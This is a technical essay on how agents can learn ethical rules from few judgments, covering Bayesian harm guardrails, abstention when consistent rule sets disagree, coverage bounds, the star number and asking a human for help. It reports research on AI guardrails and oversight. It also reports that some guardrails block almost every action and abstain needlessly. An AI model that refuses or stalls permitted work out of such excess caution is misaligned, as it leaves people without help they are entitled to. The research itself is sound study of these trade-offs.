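Averaging can also let wrong hypotheses outweigh the correct one. In *Can a Bayesian Oracle Prevent Harm from an Agent?*, Bengio, Cohen and colleagues (2024) imagine a committee of wise people whose theories fit the data equally well. One member has the correct theory, but nobody knows which one. If the committee votes on whether an action is dangerous, that member may be outvoted. It would be safer to use the highest probability of harm that any member predicts.

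A real set of hypotheses includes some very implausible ones, so their method first ranks the theories by probability. It keeps a theory if its probability is at least a fraction α of the combined probability of that theory and all those ranked above it. A guardrail then blocks an action if any of the remaining theories puts the probability of harm above a chosen limit. Bengio and colleagues prove that if

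α < δ × (the prior probability of the true theory),

then, with probability at least 1 − δ, the highest estimate among the remaining theories is never below the true theory's estimate, however much data arrives. The observations needn't be independent. When they are, a simpler test also works once there is enough data, but the theorem doesn't say how much is enough.

The guarantee requires the true theory to be among the candidates, with a prior above zero. The designer also needs some idea of how large that prior is to choose α. With equal priors on the 175 monotone rule sets, a 95 per cent guarantee requires α below 0.05/175, or about 0.0003. All three consistent rule sets pass that test easily, so the carer would have to guard against each of them.

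In each open case, each action is wrong under at least one consistent rule set, so if both mistakes count as harm, the guardrail blocks both actions. In the experiments, the simulation then ends, but the carer can't leave without in effect accepting the refusal. She could instead choose the action whose worst possible cost is lower, regardless of the probabilities. If A is greater than T, she would then try again in both open cases. This worst-case rule isn't always better for the patient's health. If A were 0.8 times T in the severe-harm case, she would accept the refusal under the worst-case rule but try again under the expected-cost rule.

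Bengio and colleagues tested their guardrails on a simulated slot machine with ten arms, which explodes if it pays out too much. The agent began with 1,024 equally likely hypotheses about the payouts. With a low α, the guardrail prevented most explosions but blocked almost every action, so the agent earned little reward. With α close to 1, explosions were frequent. At intermediate values of α, the guardrail performed much like one that averages over all the hypotheses, and sometimes worse, with both lower rewards and more explosions. The theorem's guarantee applies here only when α is below about 0.001. Bengio and colleagues list excessive caution as an open problem, because some simple theories may keep classifying harmless actions as harmful no matter how much data the agent collects.

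Bengio, Richardson and colleagues (2026), in *Safety from Honesty in a Disinterested AI Predictor*, propose a guardrail that withholds an answer if releasing it would raise the predicted log-odds of harm by more than a set amount relative to withholding it. This comparison suits the carer better than a fixed limit on harm, because doing nothing also has risks. But they define safety relative to the system's own Bayesian probabilities, and they acknowledge that a bad prior or too little data can make those probabilities wrong.

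### Where the priors come from

Tan and colleagues wanted their robot to do Bayesian inference over its norms, but knew of no principled way to choose a prior. Instead, the robot kept a single set of norms and used Bayes' rule only to work out who owned what. It looked for new norms only when more than 10 per cent of the permissions it had received conflicted with its current set.

*Equal weights* on the rule sets can favour one verdict before the learner has seen any evidence. In the case of the man whose religion forbids the antibiotic, only 20 of the 175 monotone rule sets have the carer accept his refusal, so a learner with equal priors starts out 89 per cent sure that she should press him. This does no damage if the learner treats the ethicists as infallible. But if it assumes that each of their verdicts has an independent 5 per cent chance of being wrong, then after all four verdicts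 it still gives a probability of 38 per cent to pressing him. The expected-cost rule then has the carer press him if wrongly accepting his refusal is more than 1.6 times as bad as wrongly pressing him. Most people would probably say it is, since he will almost certainly die without the drug. The rule would then go against the ethicists' verdict on a case they had judged, mainly because more of the monotone rule sets favour pressing him. With equal weights on all 262,144 verdict functions instead, the probability that she should press him would be 5 per cent.

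Another common choice is to favour simple hypotheses. *Superintelligent Agents Pose Catastrophic Risks* (2025) argues that an AI should keep track of competing explanations, because ignoring them makes it overconfident, and that it should give more weight to explanations with shorter descriptions. This is milder than following only the shortest rule set, but the weights still depend on which phrases the vocabulary includes.

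The way people learn moral rules suggests a different weighting. In *Rational Learners and Moral Rules*, Nichols, Kumar and colleagues (2016) use the *size principle*, which favours the narrowest hypothesis that fits a set of examples. If a rule forbade letting harm happen as well as causing it, it would be an odd coincidence if every example of a violation involved someone causing harm. In the medical example, suppose the ethicists had drawn their two "try again" cases independently and at random from all the cases where the carer should try again. There are 5 such cases under the most specific rule set, 6 under the middle one and 7 under MedEthEx's principle. The chances of drawing those two cases in that order are 1/25, 1/36 and 1/49, so the narrowest rule set gains the most weight.

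The three weightings lead to different advice:

| How the learner weighs the three rule sets | Probability of "try again", some harm | Probability of "try again", severe harm | Try again for some harm if A/T exceeds | Try again for severe harm if A/T exceeds |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Equally | 33% | 67% | 2 | 0.5 |
| By their wordings, with each extra rule halving the weight | 60% | 73% | 0.67 | 0.36 |
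| Equally, then by the size principle | 23% | 55% | 3.3 | 0.83 |

In the some-harm case, if the two mistakes are equally bad, the carer should try again only under the weighting that favours short texts. If wrongly accepting is three times as bad as wrongly trying again, she should accept only under the size principle. In the severe-harm case, all three weightings favour trying again unless wrongly accepting is the less serious mistake. It is doubtful that the size principle applies here, because the dilemmas the ethicists judged were chosen, not randomly sampled.

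Priors can come from experience. In experiments reported in *Moral empiricism and the bias for act-based rules*, people who had learned three rules about consequences expected the next rule to be about consequences too. People who had seen laws that punish accidents were more likely to think a new law did the same. A learner could likewise study many settled rules in medical ethics and see whether preventing harm usually counts for more than providing a benefit. That seems better than basing the prior on the number of clauses in a rule. But the learner would inherit whatever bias the existing rules share, and somebody would still have to decide which rules are similar enough to include.

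More evidence often makes the prior less important, but only if the hypotheses predict different evidence. Bengio and colleagues compare two theories of harm, one about when harm occurs and the other about when someone records it. As long as the records are accurate, both theories predict the same data, so the ratio of their probabilities never changes. The same is true of "the carer should do what is right" and "the carer should do what these ethicists say is right". More verdicts from these ethicists won't reveal a blind spot they all share.

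A learner might avoid choosing precise probabilities. The survey in *What if Pinocchio Were a Reinforcement Learning Agent* (2026) mentions a norm learner based on Dempster–Shafer theory, which allows weight to be assigned to "one of these three" without dividing it among them. This more accurately reflects what the four verdicts support. The probability of "try again" in each open case could then be anywhere from 0 to 1, so the carer would need another rule to decide what to do.

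### Whether a weighted vote can justify a verdict

Suppose an agent is describing a patient's case for a hospital newsletter, and her age, village and diagnosis would together identify her. Three equally likely rule sets each forbid publishing a different one of these details and allow the other two, so each detail has a two-thirds probability of being allowed. If the agent decides about each detail separately, and treats publishing a forbidden detail and withholding an allowed one as equally harmful, it publishes all three. This identifies the patient, although every rule set forbids publishing all three details.

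The agent could avoid this by comparing whole policies instead of separate decisions, which takes more computation. The problem doesn't arise in the carer's case. If each monotone rule set gives at least as much reason to try again when the harm is worse, so does their weighted average. Her decisions therefore stay monotone as long as the ratio A/T doesn't fall as the harm increases.

The harm figures are harder to defend. A rule set specifies what the carer should do, but not how bad it would be to do something else, so somebody has to supply A and T. People who favour different rule sets may well choose different figures. Someone who thinks it insulting to press a patient will set T high, and someone who has watched patients die of treatable illnesses will set A high. If each rule set comes with its own harm figures, the one with the largest figures can determine the decision. A rule set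 with a probability of 1 in 1,000 outweighs all the others if its supporters claim that breaking it is 10,000 times as bad as breaking any other. The worst-case rule is even more vulnerable to this problem, because it ignores the probabilities of the rule sets that pass its test.

Still, the carer can explain a decision made this way without citing any of the three rule sets. She can tell the patient that she isn't sure whether she ought to ask again, but that wrongly letting the patient fall seriously ill would be worse than bothering her unnecessarily. Most people would accept that as a reason. This explanation works in the severe-harm case because the decision is the same under any sensible choice of probabilities and harm ratings. In the some-harm case, the carer would have to add that she gave one rule set a probability of 60 per cent because its wording is short, and the patient could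 reasonably ask why that should affect her care.

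## Giving a verdict only where all consistent rule sets agree

An agent doesn't have to answer that patient's question if it gives no verdict in her case. On this view, the agent gives a verdict only when every consistent rule set gives the same one, and otherwise it *abstains*. In the medical example, it would give a verdict in the 16 settled cases, 12 of which nobody has judged, and abstain in the two open ones. Its *coverage*, the share of cases on which it gives a verdict, is therefore 89 per cent if all 18 cases are equally common. (The figures for this example again come from calculations on the published table.)

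### Why a unanimous verdict can't be wrong

Suppose the right rule set is in the hypothesis class and all the judgments so far are correct. Then the right rule set reproduces every judgment, so it belongs to the version space. If all members of the version space give the same verdict on a new case, that verdict is correct, because the right rule set is among them. The argument requires no prior probabilities or preference for short rules, and it holds no matter who chose the cases or why.

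El-Yaniv and Wiener (2010), in *On the Foundations of Noise-free Selective Classification*, prove that no other strategy that is equally certain to be right can answer more often. Suppose an agent also advised the carer to try again in the severe-harm case. The most specific rule set fits all four judgments and has her accept the refusal, so the agent would be wrong if that rule set were the right one. The same argument applies to either answer in any case where the rule sets disagree, even if the agent chooses by tossing a coin. An agent that answers whenever at least 99 per cent of the rule sets agree would have higher coverage, but the right rule set might be among the rest.

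The agent can give wrong verdicts if either assumption is false. If the ethicists were mistaken about the man who refuses the antibiotic, the agent would still accept all nine fully autonomous refusals and could be wrong about as many as seven. If the right rule set weren't among the candidates, the candidates could all agree on a wrong verdict.

Gelbhart and El-Yaniv (2017), in *The Relationship Between Agnostic Selective Classification Active Learning and the Disagreement Coefficient*, allow for mistaken judgments by keeping every rule whose error rate is close to the lowest found and answering only when all of these rules agree. The guarantee is then weaker because, although each answer matches that of the best rule in the class with high probability, the best rule can itself be wrong. Coverage also falls. If a rule set may get one verdict wrong, only 4 of the 18 medical cases receive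 an answer.

### A learner that never errs can be useless

Rivest and Sloan (1988), in *Learning Complicated Concepts Reliably and Usefully*, call a learning algorithm *reliable* if the program it produces is correct whenever it answers "yes" or "no". The program may also answer "I don't know". They point out that a reliable algorithm is easy to design, because it can ignore all the examples and produce a program that always answers "I don't know". So they also require that, with probability at least 1 − δ, the program answers "I don't know" in less than a share ε of cases, weighted by how often each case occurs.

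Their learner meets both requirements because a teacher breaks a complicated concept into simple ones and teaches them one at a time. Their example is a simplified definition of a dependant for US income tax, which combines facts about age, income, college and family ties. In each lesson, the learner lists all the formulas that fit the examples. In later lessons, it uses an example only if the formulas within each earlier list agree about it, because their shared answer is then correct. The final program never misclassifies anyone, but it might answer "I don't know" in unusual cases, such as an underage great-great-great-granddaughter.

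This approach could apply to MedEthEx, because somebody has to decide whether a refusal is fully autonomous before the rules can apply. Suppose an agent has learned about autonomy from examples, and its candidate definitions disagree about a particular patient. It can still answer if the treatment would prevent no harm and bring less than a large benefit, because the carer should then accept the refusal under either definition. That covers two of the nine combinations of harm and benefit, and the agent has to abstain in the other seven.

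### How many judgments it takes

El-Yaniv and Wiener show that an agent with a finite hypothesis class will eventually answer almost every case, provided that the judged cases and the new ones are independent random draws from the same source. The proof is short. No judged case is ever in the disagreement region. Take any fixed set of cases that makes up more than a share ε of those that arise. The probability that m random cases all miss it is less than (1 − ε)^m, which is at most e^(−εm). There are at most 2^K possible disagreement regions, where K is the number of possible cases or the number of rule sets, whichever is smaller. Adding up the probabilities gives the bound that Balsubramani (2015) states in the survey *The Utility of Abstaining in Binary Classification*. With probability at least 1 − δ,

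share of cases on which the agent abstains ≤ (K ln 2 + ln(1/δ)) / m.

In the medical example K is 18, so it takes 155 randomly drawn judgments for the bound to guarantee, with 95 per cent confidence, that the agent abstains at most 10 per cent of the time. With four judgments the bound guarantees nothing. The agent does much better than the bound guarantees because the ethicists happened to judge informative cases and because the rules are monotone, neither of which the bound takes into account.

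Certainty can require an extremely large number of judgments in larger classes. The hospital that wants to learn which of forty safeguards it must have in place before sharing a record has 2^40 candidate rules. By the bound for following a single rule, 292 random judgments are enough to be 95 per cent confident that any rule that fits them is wrong in at most 10 per cent of cases. The bound above requires about 7.6 trillion judgments to guarantee that an agent that is never wrong abstains in at most 10 per cent of cases. The first number grows with the logarithm of the number of rules, and the second with the number itself. The second is only an upper limit, and many hospitals would need far fewer judgments. But El-Yaniv and Wiener prove that for some finite classes and some sources of cases, no strategy guaranteed never to be wrong can do much better than their bound.

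With infinitely many rules, the agent may never answer. Suppose that harm and benefit can take any value, and that the right rule is to try again when a weighted sum of the two passes a threshold. On a graph of harm against benefit, this rule is a straight line with "try again" on one side and "accept" on the other. Suppose also that every case lies on one of two arcs that bulge towards each other, one on each side of the line. However many cases the ethicists judge, a new case almost always falls between judged points on its arc. Because the arc is curved, another straight line can put the new case on the wrong side and still fit every judgment. The agent therefore abstains on practically every new case, even though its class contains a perfectly correct rule and almost any line that fits the judgments would be right nearly all the time.

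This arrangement of cases is contrived. El-Yaniv and Wiener also prove that if the cases come from a mixture of bell-shaped (Gaussian) distributions, coverage does approach 100 per cent. But until an agent has seen the cases, it can't know which situation it is in.

### Counting admissions of ignorance

The coverage bound assumes random cases, but patients don't arrive at random, and an agent's own advice can affect which cases it sees next. *Knows What It Knows* (Li, Littman and Walsh, 2008) drops this assumption, so an opponent may choose the cases in any order. The learner must either answer correctly or say "I don't know", and when it says "I don't know" it is then shown the right answer. It is scored by the total number of times it says "I don't know".

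For a finite class of n rules and noise-free answers, the learner abstains at most n − 1 times. Each time it abstains, at least two of the remaining rules disagree, so the right answer eliminates at least one. In the medical example, three rule sets remain, so the agent will abstain at most twice more. It will abstain only once more if the some-harm case comes first and the ethicist says "try again", because only MedEthEx's principle fits that answer.

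The 175 monotone rule sets possible before any judgments would allow up to 174 abstentions, but the agent never has to abstain on the same case twice, so the limit is 18, one for each case. The agent can reach that limit even with the monotone condition. This happens if the carer should accept every refusal and the cases arrive in order, starting with the one that gives her the least reason to press the patient, because each answer of "accept" then leaves every later case open.

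The hospital's agent may have to abstain much more often. Suppose the forty safeguards are divided into twenty pairs. The ethics board has permitted sharing when all forty are in place and forbidden it in twenty cases, each lacking both safeguards from a different pair. New requests then arrive, each with exactly one safeguard from every pair. For each of the 1,048,576 possible combinations, only one of the remaining rules permits sharing, the one that requires exactly the safeguards present. A refusal by the board eliminates only that rule, so the agent may have to abstain on more than a million different requests. Li and colleagues show more generally that, for rules that require a list of conditions on n yes-or-no features, the number of abstentions can grow like 2^(n/2), whereas a learner that guesses "no" whenever it is uncertain makes at most n + 1 mistakes. The hospital's agent would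 make at most 41 mistakes this way, each time withholding a record that it could have shared.

A compromise is to allow a few mistakes. Balsubramani describes a method in which the user chooses a number k of tolerable mistakes in advance. Starting with N rules, the agent follows the majority as long as the minority has no more than N^(k/(k+1)) members, and abstains otherwise. After each mistake, it recalculates the limit from the number of rules left. It makes at most k mistakes and abstains at most

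(k + 1) N^(1/(k+1))

times. For the hospital's 2^40 rules, this comes to about 2.1 million abstentions with one mistake allowed, 4,096 with three and 256 with seven. The method works because whenever the majority is wrong, the agent discards all of it and only the small minority is left.

In the medical example, with three rule sets and one mistake allowed, the limit is √3, or about 1.7. The minority in each open case is a single rule set, which is below the limit, so the agent would accept the refusal in the some-harm case and try again in the severe-harm case. Whichever rule set is right, at most one of these verdicts is wrong. But somebody has to tell the agent when it has made a mistake, or it will repeat the mistake with every similar patient.

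Abstaining has the same problem. If nobody supplies a verdict when the agent abstains, the version space doesn't shrink, and the agent abstains again for the next patient with the same features. Gangrade, Kag and colleagues (2021), in *Online Selective Classification with Limited Feedback*, treat abstention as something that may go on indefinitely and has a cost, as when a doctor orders further tests instead of giving a diagnosis. They compare the learner with the best rule that makes no mistakes but may itself abstain, so they don't need to assume that any rule in the class can answer every case correctly. Over T cases, their method makes roughly T^μ mistakes and abstains on roughly T^(1−μ) more cases than that rule, where the user chooses μ between 0 and 1. With 10,000 cases and μ = ½, that is on the order of a hundred mistakes and a hundred extra abstentions, before multiplying by factors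 that depend on the number of rules. They prove that no method can improve one of these growth rates without making the other worse.

### The star number

The *star number* is a better guide than the number of rules to how often an agent must abstain. Steve Hanneke and Liu Yang introduced it in *Minimax Analysis of Active Learning* (2014). A group of s cases is a star for a rule set h₀ if, for each case in the group, the class contains a rule set that disagrees with h₀ about that case and agrees with h₀ about the other s − 1. The star number is the size of the largest star across all choices of h₀. *Agnostic Reinforcement Learning* (2025) describes it roughly as the number of "singletons", or one-case exceptions, that a class can contain.

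For a single threshold on one scale, such as "try again if the harm is at least t", the star number is 2. Only the nearest judged case on each side of the threshold matters, because moving the threshold past a more distant case would also change the verdict on the nearer one. *Actively Learning Halfspaces without Synthetic Data* (2025) proves that for rules that put one threshold on any one of d features, the star number is 2d. The values for the medical example and the hospital are calculated here:

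| Hypothesis class | Star number |
|---|---|
| One threshold on one scale | 2 |
| One threshold on any one of forty features | 80 |
| Monotone rule sets on the 18 medical cases | 10 |
| All verdict functions on the 18 medical cases | 18 |
| Lists of required safeguards, out of forty | at least 1,048,576 |
| Weighted sums of two or more continuous scores, with a threshold | infinite |

The star number limits abstention for the following reason. Draw m + 1 cases at random and treat one of them, also chosen at random, as the new case. The new case is open only if correct verdicts on the other m don't determine its verdict. The cases for which this is true form a star around the right rule set, so there are at most s of them. The probability that the new case is open is therefore at most

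s / (m + 1).

After 99 random judgments, a monotone learner would abstain on average in at most 10 per cent of cases, and an unrestricted learner in at most 18 per cent.

Over a sequence of T cases, these probabilities add up to roughly s log T. The number of abstentions is therefore *sublinear*, so the share of cases on which the agent abstains shrinks towards zero as T grows. *Adversarial Resilience in Sequential Prediction via Abstention* (Goel, Hanneke and colleagues, 2023) states that a learner that is never wrong can keep abstentions sublinear for every source of cases if and only if the star number is finite, and credits the result to Hanneke's *Refined Error Bounds for Several Learning Algorithms* (2015). However, the star number is infinite for most classes of interest, even for rules as simple as "the dose is safe between a and b".

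A finite star number doesn't always help either. The star number of 18 for unrestricted rules means that every medical case can be an exception to any pattern in the others, so the agent can only repeat the ethicists' four verdicts. For the hospital, the limit is at least a million divided by m + 1, so it is useless until the board has made millions of judgments.

These limits allow for the worst possible source of cases. If the learner knows how common each case is, it can use a less pessimistic measure, the *disagreement coefficient*. To compute it for a given rule, Gelbhart and El-Yaniv take all the rules that differ from that rule in at most a share r of cases, find the share of cases on which any of them disagree, and divide that share by r. The coefficient is the largest result for any r. In the medical example, six monotone rule sets each differ from the middle one in a single case,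 and that case is different for each. If all 18 cases are equally common, each of these rule sets differs from the middle one in only 1/18 of cases, but together they leave 6 cases open, so the coefficient for the middle rule set is 6. When the coefficient is small, rules that are nearly right can't leave many cases open between them.

### Cases of a new kind

The guarantee that a unanimous verdict is correct holds for any new case, but the guarantees about coverage assume that new cases resemble the old ones. Suppose all the judgments come from a ward where every treatment brings some benefit. A thousand correct judgments from that ward wouldn't settle either of the two open cases, so an agent that then moved to the vaccination clinic would still have to abstain on most refusals based on false rumours.

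*Beyond Perturbations* (Goldwasser, Kalai and colleagues, 2020) goes further and considers an adversary who may choose some or all of the new cases. The learner gets judged cases from an ordinary source, then sees a whole batch of unjudged cases before answering, which is called *transductive* learning. The paper's algorithm guarantees a low error rate on the batch and rarely abstains on ordinary cases, but it doesn't guarantee zero errors.

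*Theoretical Foundations of Adversarially Robust Learning* (2023) argues that to learn with arbitrary new cases, an agent must be able both to abstain and to see the whole batch in advance. For example, suppose doctors have judged many ordinary drug doses, and the highest dose judged safe is 50 milligrams and the lowest judged too high is 60. Doses between 50 and 60 must be uncommon on this ward, or the doctors would probably have judged one. If a new batch contains hundreds of them, something has changed, and the agent can abstain on them all without neglecting many ordinary patients. If the batch contains only one or two, guessing wrong on them would add little to the error rate. An agent that saw the doses one by one couldn't tell at the start which situation it was in.

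Hospitals rarely know all their future cases in advance, so Goel and colleagues consider cases that arrive one at a time. An adversary may replace any case with one of its own, but the learner always hears the correct verdict afterwards. Every mistake counts against the learner, as does every abstention on an ordinary case, but abstentions on the adversary's cases do not. An agent that answers only when all consistent rule sets agree never makes a mistake. The adversary can't make it abstain more often on ordinary cases either, because additional correct verdicts only shrink the version space. For a single threshold and T cases, this agent abstains on at most about 2 log T ordinary cases, whereas the adversary can force a learner that always answers to make mistakes in proportion to T.

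Requiring unanimity makes an agent too cautious when the class of rule sets is richer. Suppose a drug might be safe in two separate ranges of doses, but patients almost never receive a dose in the second range. The second range could be narrow and lie between any two doses already judged unsafe, so an agent that requires unanimity would keep abstaining. Goel and colleagues suggest that the agent find the nearest judged dose on each side and, if both have the same verdict, give that verdict. Each time this is wrong, the agent has found the edge of a new range, which can happen only a few times.

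They generalise this idea with the *VC dimension*, the largest number of cases for which the class contains every combination of verdicts. For each new case, the algorithm works out which part of the version space would remain after "yes" and which after "no", and measures how varied each part's verdicts could still be on a few random ordinary cases. It abstains if both parts would keep at least 60 per cent of the present variety. Otherwise, it gives the answer that would keep more. If this answer is wrong, the remaining variety drops by at least 40 per cent, which limits the number of mistakes. With VC dimension d, the algorithm makes at most d² log T mistakes on average and abstains on at most 6d ordinary cases, no matter how many cases the adversary adds.

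The algorithm needs to know how common each ordinary case is. Without that knowledge, Goel and colleagues have guarantees only for classes with VC dimension 1 and for rules that set a range for each feature, and the bounds grow roughly with the square root of T. The algorithm also learns from its mistakes, which is reasonable for many tasks but hard to justify to a patient who received the wrong advice.

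The problem also appears in research on keeping advanced AI systems under control. *Inductive ambiguity identification* is one of eight topics in *Alignment for Advanced Machine Learning Systems*, a 2016 research agenda by Jessica Taylor, Eliezer Yudkowsky, Patrick LaVictoire and Andrew Critch of the Machine Intelligence Research Institute. The goal is to get a learning system to detect and report inputs whose classification the training data don't determine, which include open cases. When the learner is a large neural network, developers can't use the solver test to find these cases, so they have to rely on a sample of the networks that fit the data.

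The guardrail that Bengio and colleagues proposed in 2024 has the same purpose but is less strict than requiring unanimity, because it can exclude a theory that has become too improbable, even if that theory never contradicts the data outright.

### When abstaining is also an act

El-Yaniv and Wiener define an agent's risk as its average error on the cases it answers, so abstaining never adds to it. The main objection to the view seems to be that abstaining can still lead to harm. A carer who goes home without a verdict has in effect accepted the refusal, and if the patient then falls seriously ill, this definition of risk doesn't count the harm.

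Defenders of this approach can reply that the hospital should decide in advance what happens when the agent abstains. For example, the hospital could adopt the worst-case rule and have the carer try again in every open case. The staff would then only have to agree that wrongly accepting a refusal is the worse mistake. They would not have to agree on how much worse it is or how probable each rule set is.

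However, an agent with a default like this treats patients as if it followed a single rule set. If the carer tries again whenever the agent abstains, her conduct matches MedEthEx's principle in all 18 cases. If she accepts the refusal whenever it abstains, her conduct matches the most specific rule set. A default that depends on the harm could reproduce the middle rule set. It could also have her try again with the patient at milder risk but not the one at severe risk, which no consistent rule set allows. The hospital therefore has to check its defaults for different cases against each other.

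Abstaining and using a default still differs from following MedEthEx's answer in three ways. The carer knows that in these two cases she is following a default, not a conclusion from the ethicists' judgments, so she has a reason to look more closely at the patient. The hospital chose the default by comparing the two mistakes, whereas MedEthEx's answer came from a preference about clauses. Abstaining can also allow a third action that the rules don't mention, such as leaving the injection available and coming back tomorrow, though that amounts to accepting the refusal if the injection only works within the next hour.

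People who weigh the rule sets by probability would also say that unanimity is the wrong test for when to abstain. Suppose abstaining does an amount of harm c, perhaps because the carer has to wait for a senior colleague. With p, A and T as before, the agent should abstain only if c is less than both pA and (1 − p)T. In the severe-harm case, equal weights give p = 2/3, so abstaining is worthwhile only if it does less than a third as much harm as needlessly pressing the patient, and less than two thirds as much as wrongly accepting her refusal. An agent that insists on unanimity ignores these harms, so it would abstain even if only one rule set in a million disagreed and the patient were getting worse while she waited. Balsubramani likewise calls the demand for zero errors rather extreme, because it treats a mistake as vastly worse than an abstention.

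This criticism is persuasive when the probabilities are credible, but in the some-harm case they depended heavily on how the learner weighted the rule sets. Abstaining in that case seems reasonable if the illness is mild and a colleague is nearby.

The same default can also be safe in one case and dangerous in another. If the hospital's agent withholds a record whenever it is uncertain, it protects patients' privacy, but it might keep an allergy warning from a doctor treating an unconscious patient.

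## Asking a person when the rule sets disagree

Someone at the hospital could probably release that allergy warning if the agent phoned to ask. On this view, an agent should consult a person when the consistent rule sets disagree, because a human answer is most useful then. Either answer rules out at least one rule set, which helps with the present patient and may help with later ones. If the rule sets already agreed, a correct answer would only repeat what the agent could work out itself.

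### When a question is worth its cost

Suppose the carer can consult an ethicist who always answers correctly, and that asking costs c in time and delay. With p, A and T as before, her best unaided action has an expected cost of pA or (1 − p)T, whichever is smaller. Asking costs only c, so, as with abstaining, she should do it if

min(pA, (1 − p)T) > c.

Asking a person isn't always worthwhile when the stakes are high. In the severe-harm case, with equal weights on the three rule sets, the expected loss from trying again is only T/3, even if wrongly accepting is ten times as bad as wrongly trying again. (These figures also come from calculations on the published table.) If phoning the ethicist is more trouble than that, the carer should just talk to the patient. Asking is most useful when both mistakes are bad, as they might be if a record contains both an allergy warning and a psychiatric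 diagnosis.

The carer can also reuse the answer. If she expects n patients with the same features, including the present one, the left side of the inequality is multiplied by n, so a question that isn't worth asking for one patient may be worth asking for twenty.

An answer about one case can settle another. In the some-harm case, "try again" settles both open cases, while "accept" leaves two rule sets and makes a second question necessary. With equal weights, the expected number of questions is

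1/3 × 1 + 2/3 × 2 = 5/3.

Starting with the severe-harm case also takes 5/3 questions on average, because "accept" there settles both cases. Under the other two weightings discussed earlier, the order matters:

| How the learner weighs the three rule sets | Expected questions, some-harm case first | Expected questions, severe-harm case first |
|---|---|---|
| Equally | 1.67 | 1.67 |
| By their wordings, with each extra rule halving the weight | 1.40 | 1.73 |
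| Equally, then by the size principle | 1.77 | 1.55 |

The better first question is the one with the more even split, and so the higher vote entropy. But settling a case doesn't always improve a decision. If wrongly accepting is the worse mistake and the weights are equal, the ethicist's answer about the some-harm case has a one in three chance of settling the severe-harm case, but the carer will try again in the severe-harm case whatever the answer is.

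Asking the ethicists about a different case could have ruled out more rule sets from the start. If they had judged the some-harm case instead of case 3 and answered "try again", only MedEthEx's principle would have fit their four verdicts. If they had answered "accept", five rule sets would have fit instead of three.

Choosing hypothetical cases helps the hospital with its forty safeguards even more. An agent that waits for requests to arrive may have to abstain on more than a million of them. It could instead ask the ethics board about a request that lacks only safeguard 1, then one that lacks only safeguard 2, and so on. Each answer shows whether that safeguard is necessary, so forty questions are always enough. After the twenty refusals described earlier, the agent would need about 33 questions on average if all the remaining rules were equally likely. The board has to be willing to judge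 requests nobody has made, and some invented cases may be too strange for people to judge sensibly.

### Rule learners that choose their own questions

A learner with millions of rule sets can't evaluate every question against all of them, so it works from a sample. Hocquette and Muggleton (2018), in *How Much Can Experimental Cost Be Reduced in Active Learning*, describe a learner whose rule sets are logic programs. It draws a pool of possible cases and a sample of programs that fit the answers so far, with more weight on simple and efficient programs. It asks about the case on which the programs' weighted vote is closest to even, adds the answer to its data, and draws a new sample.

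In one of Hocquette and Muggleton's examples, a honeybee watches another bee's dance and flies to a flower on the right. The bee may always fly right, or it may follow the direction the dance indicates. Repeating the trial with the flower on the right can't separate these two explanations, but putting the flower on the left rules out one of them whatever the bee does. Hocquette and Muggleton report that, for learning simple grammars and bee strategies, choosing questions this way at least halved the number needed to reach a given accuracy, compared with choosing them at random.

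In biology, answering a question can take an expensive experiment, so some learners take the price of each question into account. In *Human Comprehensible Active Learning of Genome-Scale Metabolic Networks* (2023), a logic-based program found all the gene functions it was asked to find, whether it chose its experiments or picked them at random, but the chemicals for the chosen experiments cost a tenth as much. A related program in *Boolean matrix logic programming for active learning of gene functions* (2024) needed only three experiments to recover the gene functions deleted from its model.

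*Active learning of digenic functions with boolean matrix logic programming* (2024) gives a bound on the saving:

chosen questions ≤ ε/(ε + φ) × random questions + a constant.

Here ε is the error the user will tolerate, and φ is the smallest share of the version space that a chosen question is certain to eliminate. If ε is 5 per cent and every question eliminates at least a quarter of the rule sets, the fraction is 1/6. If each answer might eliminate only one rule set in a million, there is almost no saving.

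Hocquette and Muggleton's learner gives zero probability to any program that contradicts an answer, so one wrong answer can permanently eliminate the right program. That risk is reasonable when the answers come from a reliable experiment, but it is greater when they come from an ethicist who is tired.

### Guarantees for agents that ask for help

A learner that explores by trial and error may harm someone before it learns better. Cohen, Hutter and Nanda (2021), in *Fully General Online Imitation Learning*, study an agent that avoids this by imitating a person, the demonstrator, and asking her to choose when its models of her disagree. It keeps the most probable models, using the same kind of test as Bengio and colleagues' guardrail. It takes each action with the lowest probability that any of these models gives it, and asks the demonstrator with the remaining probability. For example, if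 the only actions are trying again and accepting, and one model gives trying again a probability of 70 per cent and another gives it 40, the agent tries again 40 per cent of the time, accepts 30 per cent of the time and asks the other 30 per cent. If the models are rule sets that give definite verdicts, and the agent keeps every consistent one, it always asks in an open case and never in a settled one.

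Cohen and colleagues prove that an event that would be sufficiently unlikely with the demonstrator always in charge stays unlikely with the imitator in charge, even as the imitator asks questions less and less often. The proof doesn't require the environment to reset, but it does require the demonstrator's true policy to be among the candidates, and the agent's designer has to estimate that policy's prior probability.

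In an example of the method, an imitator learns from a travel agent who recommends restaurants to three fussy clients. A client quits for good once it is clear that the recommendations don't match his tastes. The imitator started with 531,441 possible models of the travel agent. Over 32,768 time steps, about 12,300 of which involved a request, it consulted her an average of 487 times, or about 4 per cent of requests. No client quit in any of the 20 runs.

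Plaut, Zhu and Russell (2024), in *Avoiding Catastrophe in Online Learning by Asking for Help*, avoid the need for priors by having the agent ask when a case is unfamiliar. In each case, the agent either acts or asks a mentor. Its payoff μ is the probability of avoiding a catastrophe, meaning any irreparable harm, in that case. The probability of avoiding catastrophe altogether is the product of these payoffs, so the agent's regret over T cases is

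R = ∏ μ(mentor's action) − ∏ μ(agent's action).

The main assumption is *local generalisation*: if the agent copies what the mentor did in a similar case, the extra risk is at most a constant L times the distance between the two cases. Plaut and colleagues prove that, even under this assumption, an agent that asks in a vanishing share of cases has worst-case regret approaching 1, meaning it almost certainly causes a catastrophe that the mentor would have avoided. If the possible cases are divided into many small sections and a coin toss determines the right action in each, the agent learns nothing about one section from an answer in another. It therefore has to guess in most sections, and the small risks accumulate.

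The agent can succeed if the mentor's policy also belongs to a known class that isn't too complicated. A class with finite VC dimension is simple enough, provided that the cases aren't too concentrated in a few places. To limit the number of mistakes, the agent gives each candidate policy a weight, asks the mentor at random times, and lowers the weight of policies that contradict her. To limit the damage from each mistake, it also checks how far the present case is from the nearest one in which the mentor took the action that the policy recommends, and asks her if the distance is too great.

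Over time, both the regret and the share of cases in which the agent asks a question provably go to zero, but this can take very long. With n features, the algorithm asks at random in a share T^(−1/(4n+2)) of the T cases, in addition to asking about unfamiliar ones. For a million cases, this share is 10 per cent with one feature, 37 per cent with three, and 92 per cent with the hospital's forty, so the hospital would be answering questions about almost every case for the foreseeable future.

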